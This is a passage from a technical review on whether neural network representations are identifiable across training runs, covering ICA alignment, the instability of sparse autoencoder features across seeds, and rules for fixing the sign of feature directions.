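A similar rearrangement occurred in two image classifiers with two-dimensional activations. The truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The networks performed about equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their representations differed, with an average canonical correlation of only 0.55. Their outputs were not close either, with a KL divergence of 1.13.

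Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance that compares log-probabilities directly, so that unlikely outputs count too. If two networks are within ε of each other by this distance, the dissimilarity of their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates and zero dissimilarity is a perfect match. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.00065 for 768 coordinates. In small synthetic tasks, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar representations.

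### Earlier layers, with room for error

Nelson and colleagues allow for imperfect agreement in their definition of statistical identifiability. Take any two sets of weights that minimise the expected loss, with representations f and f\*. The representation is ε-nearly identifiable up to a class of transformations if some transformation h in that class satisfies

‖f(x) − h(f\*(x))‖ ≤ ε

for almost every input x. The class may be the invertible linear maps, the rigid motions (rotations, reflections and shifts), or the signed permutations. Setting ε to zero gives exact identifiability.

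Their first theorem applies to layers before the last. Split a network into the part up to the chosen layer, f, and the rest, g. If two runs agree on the outputs, then g(f(x)) = g\*(f\*(x)). If g\* is also invertible, then

f\*(x) = T(f(x)), with T = g\*⁻¹∘g

so T carries one run's activations to the other's. Now suppose that g and g\* barely distort distances, changing the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. T then changes distances by a factor of at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves all distances is a rigid motion, and P. Alestalo, D. A. Trotsenko and J. Väisälä proved in 2001 that a map that nearly preserves them is close to a rigid motion. The resulting error is at most

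ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

where Δ is the largest distance between any two activations and c depends on the number of coordinates.

This bound is very loose. With three coordinates, c is about 18.8, so the permitted error is larger than Δ unless L is below about 0.0014, which means the rest of the network must preserve distances to within 0.14 percent. The rest of the network must also map different activations to different outputs, and a language model breaks this condition if its later layers discard information. The theorem gives a reason to expect a roughly rigid relation between runs, but experiments are needed to measure how close to rigid it is.

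Nelson and colleagues first tested it on pairs of autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Each one compressed images of handwritten digits into two numbers. The activation function multiplied negative values by a slope between 0, which gives ReLU, and 1, which makes the whole network linear. As the slope approached 1, the networks distorted distances less, and each pair's compressed representations matched better after the best rigid motion, roughly along the predicted curve. The networks also reconstructed the images less well. At a slope of 1, such a network can do little more than find the plane of the main principal components, with no preferred axes in it, so agreement up to rotation is unsurprising.

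### Why ICA does not need matched inputs

The second theorem of Nelson and colleagues shows that ICA can remove most of the remaining linear freedom. If f = Af\* for some invertible matrix A, whitening each run's activations leaves only a rotation or reflection between the runs, as it does between the data and the sources in the ICA model. ICA then estimates the least Gaussian axes in each run. Since the whitened activations differ only in orientation, these axes should be the same in both runs, up to a signed permutation. If the initial match has a small error ε, the final error is at most Kε + K′ε² for constants K and K′.

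Using ICA to line up the axes requires that they be a clear, unique optimum of the ICA objective, and that the algorithm find the same optimum in each run rather than stop at different local ones. The sources do not have to be independent, although ICA's recovery theorem assumes they are. If the activations are nearly Gaussian, the objective is almost flat, and K and K′ become very large.

Procrustes alignment, which rotates one posterior draw to match another in a factor model, also works between networks. The rows of the two matrices, F and F\*, are then inputs instead of tests. The solution depends on FᵀF\*, which sums the products of the two networks' activations over shared inputs. Shuffling one network's inputs would pair unrelated activations and make the fitted rotation meaningless. ICA is fitted to each network separately and relies on the shape of that network's cloud of activations,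 which shuffling doesn't change. The two networks could process different texts, as long as the texts came from the same distribution.

Researchers still need to match the ICA components of one network with those of the other. Nelson and colleagues used the Hungarian method to find the best order and signs, again by comparing activations on the same inputs. Procrustes alignment can align even two Gaussian clouds, for which ICA has no axes to find. But the axes the clouds then share may still be arbitrary, as they may be after aligning posterior draws.

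### How well trained networks align

Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of networks trained on the same data with the same objective. The table gives the average distance between the two networks' activations after each kind of alignment, as a fraction of the largest distance between any two activations. The rigid and linear fits use paired inputs. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of images.

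| Pair of networks | Signed permutation only | ICA | Best rigid fit | Best linear fit | ICA efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M language models | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 25% |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 59% |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.175 | 0.104 | 0.048 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 40% |

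ICA efficiency is the improvement from ICA divided by the improvement from the best rigid fit, both measured against a signed permutation alone. For the Pythia models, it is 0.017/0.069, or 25 percent. ICA removed only 8 percent of their total error, because even the best rigid fit left most of it.

The best linear map left 60 percent of the error for the Pythia models, compared with 18 and 22 percent for the masked autoencoders, although Nelson and colleagues call the language models' linear alignment excellent. The large remaining error is surprising because the theorem of Roeder and colleagues applies to exactly this layer of Pythia. Possible explanations include imperfect training and the many unlikely tokens in the vocabulary, which the training loss hardly constrains. All these figures come from the networks' own training data, so alignment on new data could be worse.

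*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports much better alignment between nine smaller Pythia models that differ in their seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant prediction of their average. After a Procrustes rotation estimated from a single batch of text, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its performance on the original model. The two studies use different measures. Explained variance depends mostly on the few directions in which activations vary most, so it can be high even when the other directions are poorly aligned.

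McCann also concludes that the rotation between two models is uniformly random, partly because its distance from the identity matrix almost equals √(2 × 512) = 32, the value expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. But a random signed permutation would be about as far away, so this distance can't show whether the models have different axes or the same axes in a different order. The comparisons by de Varda and colleagues are more informative. In them, the original axes have only a small advantage over random ones, which implies that reordering cannot account for most of the difference.

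Even an imperfect linear relation can be useful. *Characterizing Linear Alignment Across Language Models* describes linear maps with an added shift between the final activations of independently trained models. It reports that these maps largely preserved performance on classification and on detecting unfamiliar inputs, and that one model could sometimes generate text from another's activations.

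### From consistent axes to true ones

The third theorem of Nelson and colleagues concerns structural identifiability, and it requires assumptions about how the data are generated as well as about the network. Suppose that independent, non-Gaussian sources produce the data through a smooth process that barely distorts distances, and that an autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. The inverse of the true process is then also a perfect encoder, so it can be compared with the trained encoder as if the two came from separate training runs. This comparison shows that the learned representation is close to a rigid motion of the sources. Whitening and ICA then recover the sources up to a small error and a signed permutation. Without such restrictions, recovering the sources of a nonlinear process from unlabelled data is impossible in general.

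Nelson and colleagues illustrate the distance assumption with images of a white square on a black background. Sliding the square a given small distance changes the same number of pixels wherever it is, so the images meet the assumption if only position varies. They fail it if size also varies, because moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. The distortion factor is the square root of the ratio of the largest size to the smallest, so a fourfold range of sizes gives a factor of 2, which is far too large for the bound to be informative.

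They then trained ordinary autoencoders on four sets of images with known factors, such as the position or colour of an object, and applied ICA to the compressed representations. The table shows modularity, which is 1 if each coordinate reflects only one factor. The specialised models are three autoencoders whose training encourages them to separate the factors. The last column is for an autoencoder whose coordinates can take only a few values.

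| Images | Ordinary autoencoder | With ICA | Best specialised model | Autoencoder with discrete values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, simple shapes | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D, rendered living room | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D, rendered kitchen | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D, photographs of a robot | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

ICA greatly improved the scores on artificial images but hardly changed them on real photographs. Nelson and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, although the discrete autoencoder in their appendix did better on all four datasets. They also used the true factors to choose the training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown. The experiment also departs from the theorem by using autoencoders with twice as many coordinates as factors, which led Nelson and colleagues to skip whitening. Scores like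 these need careful interpretation. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that several other standard measures of recovery are valid only under specific conditions on the data and the encoder.

A test on cell microscopy is closer to practical use. Biologists disable a gene in some cells and look for visible effects, but images also differ for irrelevant reasons, such as which microscope or plate was used. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for cell images, to tell altered cells from unaltered ones, and tested them on plates left out of training. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the classifier ranks a random altered example above a random unaltered one.

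| Disabled gene | Original axes | Whitened with PCA | Whitened, then ICA | Whitened, then random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The random rotation is a control because it contains the same information as the ICA version and differs only in its axes. ICA scored 0.023 to 0.043 higher than the random rotation for every gene, and 0.004 to 0.025 higher than whitening alone. The axes could make a difference because the classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. A classifier that treats all directions alike would have gained nothing from ICA. The information about the altered gene was also concentrated in fewer coordinates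 after ICA. This suggests that ICA partly separated biological effects from technical ones, but the true causes are unknown, so the test can't show that any one component matches a cause.

### ICA and varimax on language models

Researchers rotated word embeddings well before they tried ICA on large language models. In 2017, Sungjoon Park, JinYeong Bak and Alice Oh rotated word vectors with methods from factor analysis to make the axes easier to interpret. Orthogonal rotations left the similarities between words unchanged. In 2023, Hiroaki Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to word embeddings and found interpretable axes, many of which had counterparts in the embeddings of other languages.

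*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) applies varimax to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Before rotating, the method tests whether the embeddings differ from a cloud of points that looks the same in every direction. This test formalizes Thurstone's warning about points that fill a circle evenly.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied ICA to the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations from each layer. The standard algorithm, FastICA, adjusts the axes repeatedly until they stop moving. On GPT-2's raw activations, all the axes settled in only 2 of 12 layers. Scaling every activation to length one, which limits the influence of extreme tokens, raised the count to 8. Accepting layers in which 95 percent of the axes had settled raised it to 10, and for the remaining layers Liu and Han reduced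 the number of components. Scaling to length one preserves a rotation between two runs, but it would break a more general linear relation, because stretching changes the lengths of different activations by different factors.

In all three models, kurtosis was close to the Gaussian value along random directions, higher along the directions of published sparse autoencoders, and highest along ICA components. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its high kurtosis is expected, but the result still shows that the activations are far from Gaussian.

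Liu and Han then examined 150 randomly chosen components, 50 from each model, and labeled 142, 127 of them with high confidence. One GPT-2 component scored about −22 on the word "after" in two test sentences, and close to zero when "when" or "through" replaced it. Others responded to citations in scientific papers or to the language of video games. The most non-Gaussian components tended to need the least context. ICA may therefore most easily pick out directions for single words and short phrases, which are also the easiest to label.

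Liu and Han fitted one network of each kind, so they did not test whether the same components return after retraining. The low ICA efficiency for Pythia suggests that many would not. But Nelson and colleagues used an ordinary version of FastICA on the full set of dimensions, and Liu and Han found that such versions often fail to converge on language-model activations. Some of the mismatch between the Pythia models may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the networks.

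## Why do sparse autoencoders trained from different seeds find different features?

ICA finds at most as many axes as the activations have coordinates. Many researchers suspect that a language model represents far more concepts than that, and they look for these concepts with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE's training starts from random weights, so researchers can train several SAEs from different starting weights on the same activations of one network and compare the features they find. Any disagreement must come from how the SAEs divide up the activations, since the network hasn't changed.

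### From activations to codes and back

An SAE turns an activation h into a list of coefficients c, the code, and then rebuilds the activation from the code:

c = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dc + m

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constant offsets b and m. Each column of D is an atom, and all the columns together form the dictionary. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero and leaves none negative. In a ReLU SAE, σ is the ReLU function. In a TopK SAE, it keeps only the k largest coefficients. Training minimises the average of

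‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σⱼ cⱼ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients, which pushes many of them to zero. A TopK SAE doesn't need this penalty, because k already limits how many atoms can be active.

The dictionary usually has many more atoms than the activation has coordinates. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used 16,384 atoms for GPT-2 activations with 768 coordinates in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Only 768 directions can all be at right angles to each other, but far more can be nearly at right angles, since the cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04 in size. If a text involves few concepts at once, their directions will interfere only slightly.

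### What sparsity settles

Sparsity removes most of the freedom to rotate that a Gaussian factor model has. If an activation equals one unit of the first of two perpendicular atoms, its code is (1, 0). Rotating the atoms by 45 degrees changes the code to (0.707, 0.707). A TopK SAE with k = 1 cannot produce this code, and the penalty in a ReLU SAE rises from α to 1.414α. An activation equal to the original second atom would now need a negative coefficient, which neither SAE allows.

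The atoms can still come in any order. Their lengths would be arbitrary too, but most training methods fix every atom's length at one. Some freedom to rotate also remains when concepts occur together. Suppose two concepts are always present, each in an amount between 1 and 2. Every activation needs two atoms, even when the atoms lie on the correct axes. Rotating both atoms by up to 26 degrees in either direction keeps all the coefficients positive, so a TopK SAE with k = 2 reconstructs the activations perfectly at any of these angles.

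Among the pairs of atoms that reconstruct every activation exactly, a ReLU SAE's penalty is smallest for (0.894, 0.447) and (0.447, 0.894), which lie along the edges of the region that the activations fill. With these atoms, the coefficients for the activation (1.5, 1.5) add up to 2.24 instead of 3. Every successful run would therefore find the same two features, but they would be incorrect because each mixes the two concepts.

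### Recognising a feature in another run

To compare two dictionaries, researchers pair up their atoms. They usually measure resemblance by cosine similarity, and often count two atoms as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7. One-to-one matching solves an assignment problem to give every atom its own partner, as in the alignment of posterior draws. Many-to-one matching pairs each atom with the nearest atom in the other dictionary, so two atoms can have the same partner. The choice of method usually matters little. Gerasimov and colleagues found that both identified almost the same set of recurring features.

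*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) summarises the matches with three measures: the average cosine with the nearest atom, the share of atoms whose nearest cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share for which the encoder and decoder give the same pairing, with both cosines above 0.7. The encoder comparison uses the rows of E, which determine when each atom becomes active.

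A cosine of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees, is very unlikely to arise by chance in hundreds of dimensions. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two dictionaries and found no matches that passed the threshold. But axes can still pass it after a large rotation within a plane. Rotating the verbal and mathematical axes of the six-test example by 45 degrees gives cosines of 0.707, so both abilities would count as recovered.

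Two atoms can point in similar directions without responding to the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two atoms can point in exactly the same direction but never be active together, or be at right angles but always active together. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of matched atoms in image models by separately removing each atom's contribution from the activations and measuring how the model's output changed. Removing the match closely reproduced the effect of removing the original atom for 12, 41 and 70 percent of matched pairs in three settings.

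### How many features return

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms on one layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varied only the initial weights. By the strict rule, 42 percent of the atoms had a counterpart in the other run. For SAEs with 131,072 atoms on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, the share was 30 percent.

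They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 percent of the atoms in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every atom had the same independent 42 percent chance of appearing in another run, only about 1 percent would be missing from all eight. So some features must recur regularly across runs while others hardly ever do.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often SAE atoms recur across seeds by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, about 75 percent did. They called an atom stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. Roughly half of the atoms were stable and a tenth were unstable.

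The unstable atoms contributed little to reconstruction. Removing them barely changed the explained variance or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov's group removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones. This more than offset the difference in how often the atoms were active, since stable atoms were active only about 2.4 times as often. Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs of two sizes on each of three language models. Atoms that carried 10 percent of the total squared activation accounted for 28 to 40 percent of the discrepancy between runs, while the strongest atoms, which carried half of that activation, accounted for only 16 to 29 percent.

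Unstable atoms also tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases such as "no longer". The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the automatic descriptions of unstable atoms and 11 percent of those of stable atoms. But a feature that does not reappear in another run can still be meaningful. One atom in Paulo and Belrose's study had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with its match in the other run, yet it responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well.

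The type of SAE greatly affects how much the learned features overlap across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even with a similar number of active atoms. The table gives some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2.

| Type of SAE | Active atoms per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
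| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |

TopK SAEs reconstruct better with the same number of active atoms, but this does not fully explain their instability. The ReLU SAE with 91 active atoms explains nearly as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 but is much more stable. In the example with two concepts that always occur together, the ReLU penalty favoured one pair of atoms and TopK did not favour any, which may explain the difference. The example also suggests why stability falls as k rises, since there are more ways to mix atoms when more are active at once.

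Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found the opposite ranking in *Position*. Among their SAEs on Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs had the highest average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, at 0.80, and ReLU SAEs scored lower. They had chosen the most consistent settings for each type. Their ReLU SAEs contained many rarely active atoms, which match poorly and lower the average. Among their TopK atoms, the average similarity was 0.51 for the least frequently active group and 0.96 for the most frequently active. The ranking of SAE types may therefore depend on the settings and on how much weight rare atoms receive.

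### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows the results for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that limits the total number of active coefficients across a batch of activations. The SAEs had 16,384 atoms and were trained on activations from Gemma 2 2B.

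| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder pick the same partner | Strict match, both cosines at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction improved much less over this range. One measure of reconstruction is the share of the language model's predictive performance that remains when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. Averaged over the BatchTopK SAEs for this model, this share was 0.7 percentage points below the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.2 points below at 50 million. An SAE's reconstructions can therefore be good long before its individual atoms stabilize.

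Each of these percentages compares a small training run with a large one, so they do not measure agreement between seeds. The runs may also have started from the same weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh's group give as examples, both atoms have the same position in their dictionaries (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). With at least 16,384 positions available, this would be very unlikely if the runs had started from independent weights. Shared starting weights would probably make matching easier, which would make the low percentages at small budgets more surprising.

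### Why the percentages are not comparable

The main results differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Model | Atoms | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Strict match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | Strict match in one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Any atom with cosine of at least 0.7, averaged over 95 runs | About 75% |
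| Lim and colleagues | Pythia 70M | 8,192 | Cosine of at least 0.7 in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of matched atoms | 0.80 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | Strict match between 50 and 500 million tokens | 29% |

Changing the rule for counting matches can change the result as much as changing the model. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, about 75 percent of atoms have a match on average across comparisons, but only about half return in nearly every run. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 50 million tokens from the language model Qwen3-8B, Ghosh and colleagues found strict matches for 73 percent of atoms at a threshold of 0.3, 49 percent at 0.5 and 18 percent at 0.7. An average cosine of 0.80 measures the similarity between atoms, not the percentage recovered. In *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics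 equations, the corresponding average is only about 0.35.

The effect of dictionary size also varies. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, quadrupling the dictionary to 65,536 atoms reduced the share of unstable atoms from 22 to 9 percent at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6 to 47 percent at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

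### Noise, short training and the wrong number of atoms

The directions of unstable atoms have something in common across runs, which suggests that these atoms are not only noise. Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the unstable atoms of one SAE from their directions, and it worked almost as well on another SAE. They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random weights. Very few of those atoms were stable, although automatic descriptions could still predict their activity well. Stability therefore reflects something that the language model learned, but an atom can have a convincing description even when the model has learned nothing.

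Short training explains part of the instability. The share of unstable features on GPT-2 fell as the training data grew from 10 million tokens, but levelled off at about 8 percent by 10 billion. More training of the same kind seems unlikely to remove the rest.

Having the wrong number of atoms can also cause disagreement between runs. Song and colleagues generated artificial activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 atoms. The best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but the average between runs was only 0.77, because each run used the surplus atoms differently. With 80 atoms for 800 features, both averages were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. A dictionary that is too small can't represent all the real features, so each run may find a different subset of them. This could explain unstable atoms with clear meanings, such as the one for Supreme Court citations.

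Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop, so the result depends on the starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) gives an example. Earlier work had found archetypal SAEs, whose atoms must stay within the region spanned by the data, to be unusually stable across runs that all began with the same dictionary. Those runs agreed perfectly before training, and training largely preserved that agreement. The experiments of Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov's group and Lim's group used different initial weights but the same order of data, which may also have made their runs more alike than independent ones.

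A local optimum could be a worse solution that training failed to improve, or one of several equally good solutions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a more stable dictionary would fit the data less well. They pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new SAE initialized with them. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so minimizing the loss does little to favor either stable or unstable atoms. Further training moved some of the atoms towards less stable directions.

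Changes to the training method can also increase agreement between seeds. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports greater agreement for both ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) improve both stability and reconstruction with small changes to TopK SAEs. Some of the instability therefore comes from the method rather than the activations.

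### Rotation within a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable atoms are different choices of axes for the same region of activation space. This is the closest counterpart of rotation indeterminacy in a factor model, where the columns of the loading matrix can change while the subspace they span stays the same. To test this, they found the main directions of the unstable atoms in one run. These directions captured the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as those runs' own main directions did.

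However, the shared region is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the atoms fill, was about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions (59 to 65 percent), compared with about 620 for stable atoms. Regions this large must overlap somewhat, since even a random 450-dimensional subspace captures on average 59 percent of the squared length of any direction. The result is still evidence of shared structure, but much weaker evidence than if all the unstable atoms lay in a few planes.

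Gerasimov's group also built an artificial example in which the cause was known. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane, and trained TopK SAEs on them. The SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly in every run. The atoms for the 20 features in the plane reappeared across runs only about a quarter of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance.

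This example shows that features confined to a small subspace can cause instability, but probably not through rotation alone. If each run had placed 20 atoms at random angles in the plane, an atom would have had a partner within 46 degrees more than 99 percent of the time. Only a quarter reappeared, which suggests that many of the learned atoms pointed partly out of the plane, or that few lay in it. Gerasimov and colleagues say the example doesn't prove that every unstable atom in a real model arises this way.

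Lim and colleagues found that atoms with many close neighbours reappeared across seeds more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region would leave more room for rotation. Having many similar atoms to match with does not fully explain the high rate, since matched atoms were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches had correlations near zero. This is good evidence that the stable atoms in crowded regions are real counterparts. It is weaker evidence about the unstable atoms, which could still be different mixtures within a region of hundreds of dimensions without being close neighbours.

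Li's experiments seem to offer a more direct test. For each atom in one SAE, he looked for a weighted mixture of all the other SAE's contributions that would have the same effect when removed. Each setting had 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs, and he found such a mixture for at most 11 of them. The second SAE therefore probably had not simply split the first one's atoms into several parts. But the search would also fail after an exact rotation. If two new atoms each carry part of both concepts, any mixture of their contributions that fully removes the first concept removes the second too.

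Comparing the codes of two SAEs would better test the analogy with factor models. Rotating a factor model produces new factors that are exact linear combinations of the old ones, so the test would check whether the unstable coefficients in one SAE are linear combinations of those in the other. Two SAEs whose atoms span the same subspace could still fail this test, because their encoders may activate those atoms on different inputs. The present evidence supports a choice of basis as one cause of instability, especially for weak features that occur together, but surplus atoms, too little capacity and initialization can produce much the same pattern. Some concepts may also lie along a curve rather than a single direction, and each run could approximate the same curve with different atoms.

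## What fixes the sign of a feature direction?

Most methods that choose a set of axes do not determine which way each axis points, because they depend on squares or other even powers. Varimax uses the squares and fourth powers of the loadings, and both stay the same when a loading of 0.8 becomes −0.8. PCA maximises variance, which is an average square, and some ICA methods use kurtosis, which is an average fourth power. A rule that fixes the sign must use something that changes when the axis is reversed, such as an odd power or a labelled example.

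Reversing an axis does not change the fit, but it reverses what a high value means, as it did for the verbal factor in the Grant-White data. The sign can also matter when researchers use a feature direction to change a network's behaviour. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) describes two such interventions. Activation addition replaces an activation h with h + αd, where d is the direction and α is the strength. Directional ablation removes the component along d, which gives h − (d·h)d when d has length one. If h is (3, 1) and d is (1, 0), adding 2d gives (5, 1), but reversing the sign of d gives (1, 1), which weakens the concept instead of strengthening it. Ablation gives (0, 1) with either sign, because d appears twice in (d·h)d and the sign changes cancel.

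### Rules for choosing a sign

The simplest rule makes one benchmark loading positive in every fit. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras describe a 2014 version that uses, as each factor's benchmark, the loading most likely to differ from zero. A weak benchmark would be unreliable. If its loading averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 31 percent of normally distributed draws will be negative, and the rule will wrongly flip them. A strong benchmark gives the draws a consistent sign, but the meaning of that sign depends on the test. Higher factor scores indicate more ability if the benchmark is a vocabulary score, but less if it is the number of spelling mistakes.

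Kaufmann and Schumacher's rule, which makes most of the nonzero loadings positive, has the same limitation and can end in a tie. After the 45-degree rotation of the six-test example, the second factor has three positive and three negative loadings. Adding one more verbal test would break the tie, but only because the researcher would then have included more verbal tests than mathematical ones.

Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, propose pointing each axis towards the data. In the singular value decomposition of a data matrix, each singular value σ has a pair of vectors, u and v, that contribute σuvᵀ to the matrix. Reversing both vectors leaves this contribution unchanged, so the sign that a program returns is a by-product of its calculations. In one of their examples, two MATLAB functions gave opposite signs for three of the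 four pairs of vectors from the same small matrix. In another, a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries contained only positive numbers, but every entry of the first vector v was negative.

To choose a sign for u, their method calculates

s = Σⱼ sign(u·xⱼ)(u·xⱼ)²

where xⱼ is column j of the data matrix. If s is negative, u should be reversed. The method does the same for v with the rows of the matrix. Because u and v must flip together, the larger of the two sums in absolute value decides if they disagree.

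Bro and colleagues describe the result as the direction in which most of the data vectors point, but squaring gives distant points more weight. If four inner products are 3, −1, −1 and −1, their signed squares sum to s = 9 − 3 = 6, so the axis points towards the single large value and away from the other three. If they are 2 and −2, s is zero and the sign is arbitrary.

Bro and colleagues tested the method on 265 photographs of faces, drawing 200 at random for each run. Without the correction, the second component and occasionally the third came out as photographic negatives in some runs. The method made the signs consistent. It uses information from the data, unlike the common practice of making the largest entry positive, which they call ad hoc. But it cannot determine which end of a component is desirable. In the table of countries, the corrected vector points towards both longer lives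 and more heart disease.

A similar rule chooses the sign that makes skewness positive, which uses cubes instead of signed squares. Skewness is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation, so reversing the axis reverses its sign. A concept with the value 1 in a tenth of texts and 0 in the rest has a skewness of 2.67, so the rule points the axis towards the presence of a rare concept. It would probably reverse the GPT-2 component that scored about −22 on the word "after" and close to zero on its replacements. For a concept present in nine-tenths of texts, however, the rule would point the axis towards the concept's absence. A symmetric distribution, such as the Gaussian, has zero skewness, so sampling noise would determine the sign.

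Outside knowledge can determine what each end of an axis means. Foo and Shim suggest using genes known to become more active in a pathway. If those genes load negatively on the factor for that pathway, the researcher reverses the factor's sign. A labelled example fixes the sign of a feature direction in the same way.

### One-sided and two-sided codes

A ReLU or TopK SAE fixes the sign of each atom by construction, because its coefficients cannot be negative.

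The disadvantage is that two opposite concepts usually need two atoms. Suppose that male words add 2d to an activation, female words add −2d, and other words add nothing. An SAE can use one atom for d and another for −d. It could instead use a single atom by putting −2d into its constant offset and using coefficients of 0, 2 and 4 for female, neutral and male words. But that atom would be active on every neutral word, making the code less sparse. Nelson and colleagues report in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that trained dictionaries often contain an atom and its approximate opposite.

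Zhu and colleagues propose a TopK SAE that allows negative coefficients. If u is the list of values before the SAE sets most of them to zero, their function is

AbsTopK(u)ᵢ = uᵢ if |uᵢ| is among the k largest absolute values, and 0 otherwise

For u = (3, −4, 1, −0.5) and k = 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −4, 0, 0). AbsTopK gives the closest list to u with at most k nonzero entries. Setting uᵢ to zero adds uᵢ² to the squared distance, so the closest list keeps the entries with the largest squares. If the coefficients must also be non-negative, the same argument gives TopK.

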